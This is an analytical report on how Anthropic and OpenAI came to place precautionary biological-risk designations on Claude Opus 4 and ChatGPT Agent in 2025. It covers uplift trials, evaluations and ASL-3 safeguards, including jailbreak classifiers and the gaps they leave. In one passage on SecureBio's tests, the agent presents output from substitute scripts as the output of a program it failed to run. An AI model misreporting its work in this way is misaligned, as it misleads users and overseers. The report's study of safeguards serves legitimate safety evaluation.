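# Precautionary high-risk designations of AI models in 2025 and what they show about offensive capability

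## What is a precautionary designation?

In May 2025 Anthropic released a language model, Claude Opus 4, under stricter protections than any of its earlier models. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a system that browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf, and treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Both companies were concerned that their model might help someone with little training make a weapon capable of mass harm, but neither had shown that it could. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2025), the report on the model's testing, that it could not "clearly rule out" the danger, and called its step a "precautionary, provisional action". OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it lacked "definitive evidence" of the dangerous ability and had chosen "a precautionary approach".

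A precautionary designation is a developer's decision to treat a model as having crossed a danger threshold because the developer cannot show that the model is below it. These designations depend on a type of company document that did not exist before 2023.

### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a developer's written plan for models that may become dangerous ("frontier" models are the most capable of their time). METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of them contained thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The early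 frameworks were voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and follow one, and OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements of this sort.

The developer first writes down a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, and the protections that a model at that level would need. It does this in advance. Anthropic numbers its sets of protections. AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) was the default for all its models until May 2025, and ASL-3 is the next level. OpenAI has two capability levels, High and Critical.

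Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, a model needs a full assessment if its "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms, has increased at least fourfold, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting techniques have accumulated. In the assessment, staff map the ways an attacker might use the model, run tests and forecast how far the results could improve before the next round. They must also try hard to draw out the model's best performance, using versions that haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests, since an attacker might get round the refusals or steal the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, every covered model goes through automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a capability threshold. The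 company can add "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or probing by outside experts.

The company then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the protections must be in place before release. ASL-3 requires deployment protections, meant to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security protections, meant to stop criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). OpenAI also asks for safeguards against misuse and tighter security. A developer that cannot supply the protections is supposed to hold the model back, so applying the label can delay a release.

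### The two thresholds in force in 2025

Anthropic's threshold is called CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each company made its designation under a recent version of its safety framework. Anthropic's took effect on 14 May 2025, the month the company released Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI's dates from 15 April 2025, about three months before the company released ChatGPT Agent.

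| | Anthropic: CBRN-3 | OpenAI: High, biological and chemical |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
| Help with what | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, CBRN weapons | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| How much help | Enough to "significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
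| Compared with what | Online resources at the level of 2023 | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 |
| Attacker's means | Funding and up to one year | Not stated |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds cover help to nearly the same group of non-experts and reflect nearly the same worry, that a model could enable more people to attempt an attack. Help to experts and state programmes falls under higher thresholds. Anthropic's stated scope is wider, since it includes nuclear and radiological weapons and covers using a weapon as well as making one, but both companies concentrated on biology in practice. OpenAI uses biological tests as the indicator for the whole category, and Anthropic ran no chemical or nuclear tests itself on Claude Opus 4, relying on government partners for those.

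Much of the wording leaves room for judgement. Neither company's framework quantifies "significantly" or "meaningful". Anthropic did set figures for one test of Claude Opus 4, a trial with human participants. It would see significant additional risk if people with the model scored at least five times as high as people without it, and would consider the risk acceptable at 2.8 times or less. For the overall threshold, Anthropic says in a footnote to its policy that it is unsure how to choose a specific cut-off, and it keeps a confidential list of capabilities that would prompt stronger measures. Its policy also defines CBRN-3 in two ways. In the main text, the model must help people create or obtain *and* deploy a weapon; in the appendix, help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying one is enough. A model that was very useful at one stage and useless at the others would meet the appendix's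 definition but arguably not the main text's. OpenAI's wording also varies. Its system card for ChatGPT Agent gives the threshold as meaningful help to a novice in causing "severe biological harm", without mentioning 2021. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### Uplift and its baseline

Both definitions are based on uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. The size of the uplift therefore depends on those resources as well as on the model.

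In an invented example, examiners mark novices' written plans for a difficult laboratory project out of 100. Novices average 15 marks with the tools of 2021, 20 with the tools of 2023, and 50 with everything on the market the day before a new model comes out, including older chatbots. With the new model, they average 60. The new model's uplift is therefore fourfold against the 2021 tools, threefold against the 2023 tools and 1.2-fold against the tools available the day before its release. If a company had set its threshold at 3.5-fold, the model would exceed it on the 2021 baseline but not on the 2023 one.

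Anthropic reports the result of its own uplift trial as a ratio, so it needs to be read alongside the raw scores. A rise from 1 mark to 4 is a fourfold uplift, but novices using the model would still fail badly.

A baseline fixed in the past counts all the progress since that year. Anthropic says it wants to know how much risk current generations of models are creating compared with the world of 2023. This guards against risk building up gradually, with each model adding a little to the last and no single release looking dangerous. But a model can also cross the threshold while giving an attacker hardly anything that a rival's product did not already offer. In the example, the change for attackers on the day of a release is the 1.2, while the thresholds refer to the 3 or the 4.

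OpenAI's 2021 baseline is the stricter of the two, other things being equal, because ChatGPT and the public chatbots that followed it did not yet exist. Anthropic's phrase "2023-level online resources" leaves it unclear whether the chatbots of 2023 count. Experimenters cannot give a control group the internet of an earlier year, and Anthropic concedes that the comparison is hard to make in practice. In its trial for Claude Opus 4, the control group used basic internet resources as a stand-in for the policy's baseline.

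### Ruling out a capability and demonstrating one

Anthropic sorts its tests into two kinds. If a model misses the target score on a rule-out evaluation, testers conclude that it lacks the ability being tested and is below a capability threshold. A rule-in evaluation, which can establish that a model is above the threshold, has a higher bar, usually involves a trial with human participants, and is much harder to run. Most of the tests in Anthropic's system card are rule-out evaluations.

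A rule-out evaluation works like a driving theory test. A candidate who fails is not ready to drive, but one who passes may not be ready either, because the test involves no driving. Similarly, a model that does badly on questions about laboratory work is unlikely to make a novice into a competent biologist. A good score removes one reason for thinking the model couldn't do this, but doesn't show that it could. The novice would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and a written test covers none of these.

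A precautionary designation applies when tests neither rule out a dangerous level of capability nor establish it. For one set of long virology tasks, for example, Anthropic treats a score under 50% as ruling that level out, a score over 80% as ruling it in, and anything between as a reason for more evaluation. A developer can truthfully say "we could not rule it out" about a model just below the dangerous level or one well above it.

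Two further features of the procedures make it harder to rule out a capability. Anthropic's staff have to show that a model is unlikely to reach the threshold even after foreseeable improvements in the methods people use to get more out of it, with some headroom in case someone fine-tunes or steals it. A model could therefore be below the threshold when tested and still not be ruled out. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways of prompting it or connect it to better tools, so a low score gives only limited reassurance. Both positions are reasonable for a company trying to avoid a catastrophe, but they increase the number of models that get a label without having the ability it describes.

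### Acting as if the threshold were crossed

The two companies differ in how firmly they commit themselves to a course of action. Anthropic has an explicit rule that its staff must make a positive case that a model is far enough below the threshold to stay at ASL-2. If they cannot, Anthropic says, "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". The company then applies ASL-3 and checks that the model does not need ASL-4. Anthropic expected to use this rule. In a footnote, it foresaw a possibly "substantial period" when it could not show that models were close to the threshold but still could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction.

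Read literally, this makes precaution compulsory. In its May 2025 announcement, Anthropic wrote more softly that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". The difference affects what an outsider can infer from the label. The designation reflects test results if staff tried and failed to show that the model was below the threshold, but it partly reflects planning if the company had already settled on ASL-3 for its next big model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) contains evidence of such a plan. Anthropic also reserved the right to remove the protections if it later concluded that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold.

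OpenAI's framework has no matching rule. If a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, the company commits to start work on safeguards before it makes a formal determination. It bases that determination on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Its reviewers can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research, and they do not have to assume that it has crossed while the question is open. OpenAI therefore used its discretion when it treated ChatGPT Agent as High, and another company with the same evidence and framework could have released the model without that label.

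Senior executives make the decision at both companies. At Anthropic, a testing group called the Frontier Red Team writes a report on the model's capabilities, and a second internal team criticises it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, then decide which standard applies. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, receive the reports. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel appointed by the company's leadership, reviews the evidence and recommends a decision. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without the panel, though the board may reverse it. Neither company needs a regulator or outside scientist to agree. Anthropic promises to notify the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 and to commission an outside review roughly once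 a year, but the reviewers check only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions are right.

### The label as evidence about attackers and defenders

There is little public evidence for comparing what attackers and defenders gain from AI. Designations are appealing evidence because they are dated and come from people who have tested the model with its refusals removed, which outsiders rarely get to do. But a designation records a decision made under uncertainty, which depends on how much harm a mistake could do as well as on what is likely to be true. An OpenAI staff member quoted in Fortune (2025) could not "say for sure" that ChatGPT Agent would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but still thought that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". These views are consistent, because even a modest probability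 is sufficient reason to act if the possible harm is large enough.

Expert reviews of the field are similarly cautious about the designations. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says developers added safeguards despite incomplete evidence about real-world risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several major developers did so in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices. The 2026 report also describes substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises biological and chemical risk overall. Some experts think that equipment, regulated materials and the difficulty of the procedures are still serious obstacles.

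The designations provide almost no information about how much a model could help defenders. Anthropic justified its CBRN-3 threshold partly by saying it saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". This is an assumption behind the threshold, and the tests for crossing it do not measure how the same model might help vaccine developers or firms that screen orders of synthetic DNA. For cyberattacks, by contrast, Anthropic set no threshold in 2025 and left open the possibility that defensive uses of the same skills would make stronger protections unnecessary.

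## Why did Anthropic apply ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4?

Anthropic began planning for ASL-3 with an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It released that model, its most capable at the time, under ASL-2 in February 2025. According to the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the model was far enough below the ASL-3 thresholds for ASL-2 protections to remain appropriate, but there was a "substantial probability" that the next model would need more.

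Before the February decision, the testing team and its internal critics went through several extra rounds of argument because the first results were hard to interpret. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already matched or beat people on a number of automated biology tests. It scored 69.7% on a long virology task, inside the 50–80% band that Anthropic treats as inconclusive. In trials of weapons planning, people with the model scored about twice as high as people without it. But no participant in either group produced a convincing plan without critical failures, which are mistakes that would make a real attempt fail. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model's total help was still limited.

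### What Anthropic had and had not determined

After that launch, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next top model "even if we had not yet determined that they were necessary". It said it wanted the protections ready before a model required them, and it expected the first version to have faults that would show up only in use.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, it had not determined that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, but could not rule out that further testing would show it had. It had ruled out the need for ASL-4 in Opus 4, and for ASL-3 in Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside it. Anthropic was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and explained that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model gets closer to a threshold.

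Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the new protections were adequate. It describes the possibility of AI helping individuals to make and use such weapons as "uncertain and not yet empirically established".

Anthropic writes that its testing focused on ruling out ASL-4 for both new models and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. It did not prioritize ruling out ASL-3 for Opus 4, which makes sense if the company already intended to apply ASL-3 to that model. The results still mattered, because Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on several tests, and several outside testers told Anthropic that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried. But Anthropic would probably have released Opus 4 under ASL-3 even if its scores had been somewhat lower.

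### The weapons-planning trial

The evidence closest to the CBRN-3 threshold came from an experiment with human participants. Anthropic recruited them through two firms, SepalAI and Mercor, and put them in groups of 8 to 10. Each participant had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards and could use its extended reasoning mode and research tools. Participants could use any software but got no hints about how to use it. Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

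The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic reports an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, but Anthropic later wrote in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that plans made with the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer of them.

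Anthropic reports the averages with margins of plus or minus 13 points for the control group, 11 for Sonnet 4 and 13 for Opus 4, but doesn't define these margins. They could be standard deviations, which describe how widely individual participants' scores vary, or standard errors or confidence intervals, which describe how uncertain the average is. In groups this small, a standard deviation of 13 points would mean a standard error of only 4 or 5 points.

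Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and credits only Anthropic with a trial of this kind, although Meta had earlier run a text-based one for Llama 3. Anthropic cites a similarly designed 2023 experiment, which found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with a language model and plans written with the internet alone.

#### Where the reference points came from

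Anthropic judged the trial against the two figures given earlier, 2.8 times (acceptable) and 5 times (significant additional risk). Both date from the Claude 3.7 Sonnet assessment. Before that trial, the company had registered a different criterion, under which an average score of 80% among people using the model would indicate ASL-3 capability and a score below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. It then added the two ratios on the basis of "further threat analysis", which it has not published.

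The ratios were meant for a "real-world" trial, in which people would need practical skill, materials and persistence as well as a plan. Anthropic applied them to written plans instead and called this conservative. The reasoning is that a chatbot can improve a document much more easily than it can improve laboratory work, so a given ratio on paper probably corresponds to a smaller one in practice. Anthropic says it is not sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world, and that its best estimates depend on a probabilistic model.

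Ho and Berg (2025), writing for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, pointed out that the upper figure also has an arithmetical problem. With a control group at 25%, a fivefold uplift would require a score of 125%. Unless the rubric allows scores above 100%, which Anthropic doesn't specify, no model could have achieved more than a fourfold uplift in this trial. Anthropic gives an alternative trigger, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but doesn't define it. If it means an average score of 80%, as in February, a model could have reached it, and Opus 4 fell 17 points short. If it means a gain of 80 points over the control group, it would have required a score of 105%.

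The lower figure, an uplift of 2.8 times, corresponds to a score of 70% here, and people using Opus 4 scored 63%. Taken literally, the result was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic called it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". The trial therefore prompted the label even though the result was below the company's threshold, which is consistent with the safety margin in its policy.

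How close Opus 4 came to the 2.8 mark depends partly on the grading. In February, Anthropic reported an uplift of about 2.1 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In May it reported 1.53 times for the same model, because Deloitte had updated the rubric. On the newer rubric, the step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 is from 1.53 to 2.53, much larger than a comparison of the two system cards suggests. But the new rubric also lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio by about a quarter, which is more than the gap of about a tenth between Opus 4 and the 2.8 mark.

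### The other biology tests

Anthropic ran six more evaluations aimed at the ASL-3 threshold. The table shows the trial and the five evaluations for which Anthropic had set a score or standard in advance.

| Test | Mark set by Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial | Acceptable at 2.8× or less; significant risk at 5× or more | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
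| Long virology task 1 | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | Lower than Sonnet 4 | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | Lower than Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than or equal to experts on 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Evading DNA-order screening | A workable design that also passes several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
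| LAB-Bench (four biology tasks) | Human level on all four | Not reached | Not reached | Reached on three |

The two long virology tasks raised the most concern. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, helped develop them, along with Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science. They test whether a model with software tools can complete a multi-step project, from design to laboratory instructions. Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task, above the threshold Anthropic had set for ruling in ASL-3 capability. Anthropic did not draw that conclusion, and wrote only that the model's performance on the two tasks "increases our level of concern".

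There are two reasons to discount the 83%. First, it is the best of five attempts, and someone without expertise might not know which answer to trust. Anthropic makes the same argument about a different biology test, where it prefers the average score because an attacker could not check the answers. Second, the gains over earlier models came mainly from the design part of the task, with less improvement in the laboratory instructions. Even so, the system card doesn't explain why this threshold wasn't decisive, and a reader who knew only the preset thresholds would have expected an explanation.

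The Virology Capabilities Test, also by SecureBio, covers practical problems in virology laboratories, often with images. Opus 4 beat the experts, but so had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic called the test saturated. Ho and Berg reserve that word for tests on which models are close to a perfect score, and by their definition this was the only widely used biology test that was not saturated. They also found it the most informative of these tests, because the questions draw on know-how that is hard to find online. Still, Anthropic could not use it to distinguish Opus 4 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had already passed it and remained at ASL-2.

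On the weapons knowledge questions, Opus 4 scored far below the threshold and did no better than older models. Anthropic places limited trust in this result because humans graded the answers and the scores vary. For example, it reported 17 correct answers for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and 18 in May. In the DNA-order screening test, models sometimes produced a workable design and sometimes got past a screening check, but none did both.

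LAB-Bench is a public set of questions from the research organisation FutureHouse. Opus 4 reached human level in three of the four tasks Anthropic chose and did substantially worse than people at reading scientific figures. In February, Anthropic called LAB-Bench saturated and no longer valid for ruling out a capability. In May, it listed the test again with the same threshold but without that warning.

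#### What the expert testers found

In the sixth evaluation, Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days questioning the models (red-teaming), including some with refusals removed, to see how much they would help with weapons development. Instead of using a numerical threshold, the experts reported whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk.

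For Opus 4, they noted "substantially increased risk" in certain parts of the route to a weapon. It answered questions on some topics more accurately and completely than earlier models, but still did poorly in other key parts of the route. Anthropic said both new models made critical errors that would have prevented success "for many actors". The corresponding finding about Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February was that its errors would have prevented real-world success, without the qualification "for many actors".

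All of this evidence concerns written answers. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge, and that the experts it had surveyed disagreed about how serious a barrier the need for that skill was. Its only laboratory evidence was a small pilot in 2024, in which eight people did basic biology procedures, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic observed no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, with or without Claude. The pilot had too few participants, and its procedures were too simple, to show much about either the model or the barrier.

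Ho and Berg concluded that such evaluations do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. But they thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the same evaluations leave the danger plausible. Their assessment fits the results in the table. Opus 4 fell short of most of the marks, passed one that older models had also passed, and exceeded one rule-in mark on a best-of-five score. These results do not establish that Opus 4 has the capability, but they are too strong to show that it is absent, as Anthropic's rules require.

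### Why Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under the older protections because it looked much more like Claude 3.7 Sonnet than like Opus 4. Its uplift in the planning trial was 1.70 times, compared with 1.53 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Deloitte's testers found it clearly less capable than Opus 4 and similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with improvements too small to increase the likely harm. It scored slightly lower than its predecessor on the Virology Capabilities Test.

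The case for keeping Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 was weaker in two places. First, the trial participants used an early version that was "likely less capable" than the one released, so the final model's effect may be larger than 1.70. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision. Second, Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the long virology tasks, between the 50% rule-out and 80% rule-in thresholds, a range that calls for further evaluation. Anthropic noted that the scores were below 80%, but the 50% threshold is more relevant for a model that is to stay at ASL-2. The company relied instead on the overall pattern.

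Anthropic used the same tests, graders and policy for both models but reached different results, so "cannot rule out" was a finding about Opus 4 and not a phrase it applied to every model it released that spring.

### Why Anthropic ruled out ASL-4

The ASL-4 threshold for CBRN weapons concerns substantial help to state programmes with moderate resources, for example in designing new weapons or greatly speeding up existing work. Anthropic used three evaluations, and Opus 4 performed about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in each.

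One test was a set of "creative biology" questions about modifying harmless organisms. Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 (±0.08) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.41 (±0.1). The test has no clear pass mark and no measured human baseline, though its makers expected experts to score only about 10%. Anthropic treated the result as weak evidence and warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which each model is only slightly better than the last, so people comparing successive models can miss that an important threshold has been crossed.

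Another evaluation consisted of six computational biology tasks developed with the company Faculty. All the models scored clearly below the rule-out bar on four tasks. On the other two, a substantial number of answers passed the lower of two thresholds. Anthropic found that models could sometimes get high scores by looking up or remembering published results, which is not the ability the tasks were designed to measure.

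For the third, one expert in bioengineering and biosecurity questioned the model over two days. Opus 4 gave some uplift in at least one place but was about as capable as a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its refusals removed. The expert thought Opus 4 was unlikely to help specialists to a concerning degree.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was still far from ASL-4. The three results are consistent, and because the bar for ASL-4 is much higher, the conclusion is easier to accept than a similar claim about novices would be. But none of the evaluations is strong evidence on its own, and Anthropic called its account of the ASL-4 danger preliminary.

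### What the ASL-3 protections consist of

The deployment protections are aimed at "universal" jailbreaks, methods that reliably get around the model's refusals for question after question. Anthropic and the experts it consulted expected that a non-expert attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and would therefore need a jailbreak of this kind.

The main new defence is a set of classifiers, separate language models that scan user inputs and Claude's outputs and block a narrow range of harmful content as it appears. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless exchanges. At first they covered only the biological part of the CBRN threshold. Slower and more powerful classifiers check conversations afterwards for attacks the first set missed. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, hires firms to watch for them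 on public forums and black markets, and retrains the classifiers when it learns of new ones. Some vetted organisations with a legitimate need can get an exemption.

Anthropic supported this design with results from a public contest against an earlier version of the classifiers. Of 339 people who got past the defences on the first of eight questions, only four got past them on all eight. This evidence is indirect because the earlier classifiers dealt with chemical weapons and were larger than the ones Anthropic deployed. Before release, testers also found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks in the new system, and Anthropic says it had remedies for them.

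The company set limited aims for these measures:

- They do not try to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts, or from using jailbreaks that work only on particular questions.
- They give less protection against an attacker who needs only a little guidance, or who takes a route to a weapon that Anthropic did not focus on.
- They do not have to work all the time. Anthropic expected a highly effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten.

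The security protections matter because anyone who stole the model's weights could run it without classifiers. Anthropic added more than 100 controls. Employees who want access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and company computers run only approved software. The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems where the weights are stored. A large model's weights take up so much space that a thief would need a long time to copy them out and would be more likely to get caught. This limit was still preliminary in May 2025.

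The ASL-3 security standard covers attacks by most non-state groups and untargeted attacks by states. It does not cover states that specifically target Anthropic or, under the policy as revised that month, employees who have or can request access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic justifies excluding the most capable states by arguing that the model would add little to the harm they can already do.

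### What Anthropic's chief scientist told the press

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief scientist, discussed the decision with TIME. He said that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible" (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). He also said, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

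The second statement closely matches the company's documents. The first goes further because it refers to a positive result from modelling, and Anthropic has not published the model, so no one can check it. The published evidence is less specific, consisting of written plans that all had critical failures and test scores that mostly fell short of the thresholds the company had set. Because Kaplan said "might", his remark could mean only that Anthropic had not ruled out the danger, but a newspaper reader would reasonably take it to mean that tests had found something.

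Kaplan also told Perrigo that Opus 4 had performed at a "significantly greater" level in the trials than both Google search and earlier models. The average scores support this comparison, but it leaves out that the uplift was below the level Anthropic considered acceptable, which the company did disclose in its system card.

Kaplan, like the documents, made modest claims about the protections. He said that the company was trying to block only the most destructive biological weapons, such as those that could cause a pandemic, and he did not claim that the safeguards were perfect. He was cautious because of the scale of the possible harm. Most other methods open to a terrorist might kill 10 or 100 people, while COVID had killed millions. By September 2025, Anthropic was placing the risk among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and acknowledged that its own staff disagreed about how large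 it was.

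## Why did OpenAI treat ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology?

OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, released on 17 July 2025, as High capability in biology on the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group, even though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It based the decision on a trend, without an uplift figure like the one Anthropic had for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI wrote that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High capability, and the new system was slightly better. The company believed that several recent improvements, each of which might look minor, could together carry a model across the threshold.

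This reasoning deals with the "frog-boiling" problem that Anthropic described in its ASL-4 tests. It explains why the label must come somewhere in a series of small steps, but not why OpenAI applied it to ChatGPT Agent rather than to o3, the reasoning model it had released three months earlier.

### Five months of warnings

OpenAI first warned of High capability in biology in February 2025, when it released deep research, a system that browses the web and writes long reports. The *Deep research system card* rates the system Medium for chemical and biological threats because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI added that, according to several tests, its models were close to giving novices meaningful help, and that it expected them to do so "in the near future". Experts with limited experience of the system thought it would not yet fully enable the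 average novice.

In its framework dated 15 April, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology. It released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, the same month. Its Safety Advisory Group found both below High, and the *o3 and o4-mini system card* repeats the February warning almost word for word.

In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published on 18 June 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach High capability, and that it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards. It conceded that its assessments depended on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a biological weapon and could not definitively predict misuse. It had already put early versions of the planned safeguards on o3 and other models that it considered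 below the High threshold.

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent four weeks later. Like Anthropic, it had prepared for the label before publishing results for the model that received it. But Anthropic had decided to protect its next top model whether or not the model needed protection, while OpenAI had forecast that a model would soon reach the threshold. Such a forecast can affect the later judgement, because reviewers who expect a model to reach the threshold need less evidence to conclude that it may have done so. The published documents don't show how much this mattered.

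### The automated tests

OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent four automated biology tests that it had also used on o3 in April. OpenAI ran most of them on a "helpful-only" version of the agent, trained to answer even unsafe requests.

| Test | What it measures | ChatGPT Agent | Earlier models | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Accurate detail on five stages of creating a biological threat | Above 20% at every stage | o3 with browsing also above 20% at every stage | None given |
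| Virology troubleshooting | 350 unpublished questions about laboratory problems, some with images | Above 40%, but no higher than earlier models | All above 40% | Average of 40% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Finding and fixing errors in 108 common laboratory procedures | Highest of the models, but below 42% | All below 42% | Median expert 42%; expert consensus 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Know-how that people usually gain only by working in the field | Between 63% and 80% | All between 63% and 80% | 80th-percentile expert 63%; expert consensus 80% |

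ProtocolQA was the only test that set the agent apart from its predecessors, and the agent still did worse on it than a typical scientist with a PhD. In April, OpenAI had reported that a helpful-only version of o3 with browsing scored 43%, above the median expert. By July, it had lowered that score to below the expert median after removing more cases in which the model might have found the answers online.

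The February results also weaken the case that ChatGPT Agent crossed a threshold. OpenAI reported that deep research had scored up to 62% on the virology questions, 28% on ProtocolQA and 72% on tacit knowledge, which already put it on the same side of every human baseline in the table as ChatGPT Agent in July. OpenAI had also warned in February that the long-form questions, which have no human baseline, were close to saturation.

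The system card gives none of the preset scores that OpenAI's framework calls for. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an analysis from the AI Lab Watch blog, calls it "very unclear" how OpenAI thinks the results translate into risk. It also notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and that OpenAI never explained why this was not meaningful uplift. If the four tests were the only evidence, it would be hard to justify giving ChatGPT Agent a label that o3 had not received.

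OpenAI found the agent about as capable as o3 in both biology and cybersecurity. It treated the agent as High in biology but not in cybersecurity, because it thought o3 had already been very close to the High threshold in biology.

### What the outside experts found

The evidence for a real change in capability comes mostly from manual testing. Eight members of SecureBio's AI group used the helpful-only version of the agent through ChatGPT. They found it better than o3 on tasks that gain a lot from searching and combining several sources, and roughly as good on tasks that gain little. They thought this gave the agent some qualitatively new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

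The clearest number comes from World-Class Biology, a set of extremely difficult questions that SecureBio wrote with highly experienced biologists. SecureBio chose ten that depended mainly on a thorough search of the scientific literature and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT Agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs. With only ten questions, a model with a 15% chance on each would get four or more right about one time in twenty. Choosing questions that o3 tended to fail also favours any other model in the comparison.

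SecureBio found that the agent did no better than o3 on its Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic had also used. Of the 25 questions SecureBio gave it, the agent failed the 15 that o3 usually failed and answered the 10 that o3 could answer. It did worse than o3 on two unpublished tests of practical laboratory knowledge. But the product had apparently changed during testing, and the agent was answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of working through long chains of searches and code, so these results are poor evidence of whether it was more capable than o3.

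SecureBio also tried tasks that required the agent to act:

- It got a perfect score in nearly every run when designing DNA fragments for a common laboratory technique.
- It partly succeeded at a task about obtaining a pathogen despite an existing control, and could avoid an error that had often defeated earlier models.
- It could not install or run a protein-design program. It wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's own, which a novice might not notice.

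Two virologists from SecureBio spent about ten hours testing the agent. They noted that it gave more accurate citations than earlier models, which made information in obscure publications easier to reach. It could also handle background, experimental design and practical advice in a single request, while earlier models needed more steps.

OpenAI separately invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to use the helpful-only agent for three to five hours each. They rated its answers to knowledge and troubleshooting questions as equivalent to a subject-matter expert's. It did worse at carrying out actions, perhaps because of incomplete responses and technical faults. On average, the experts rated success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10.

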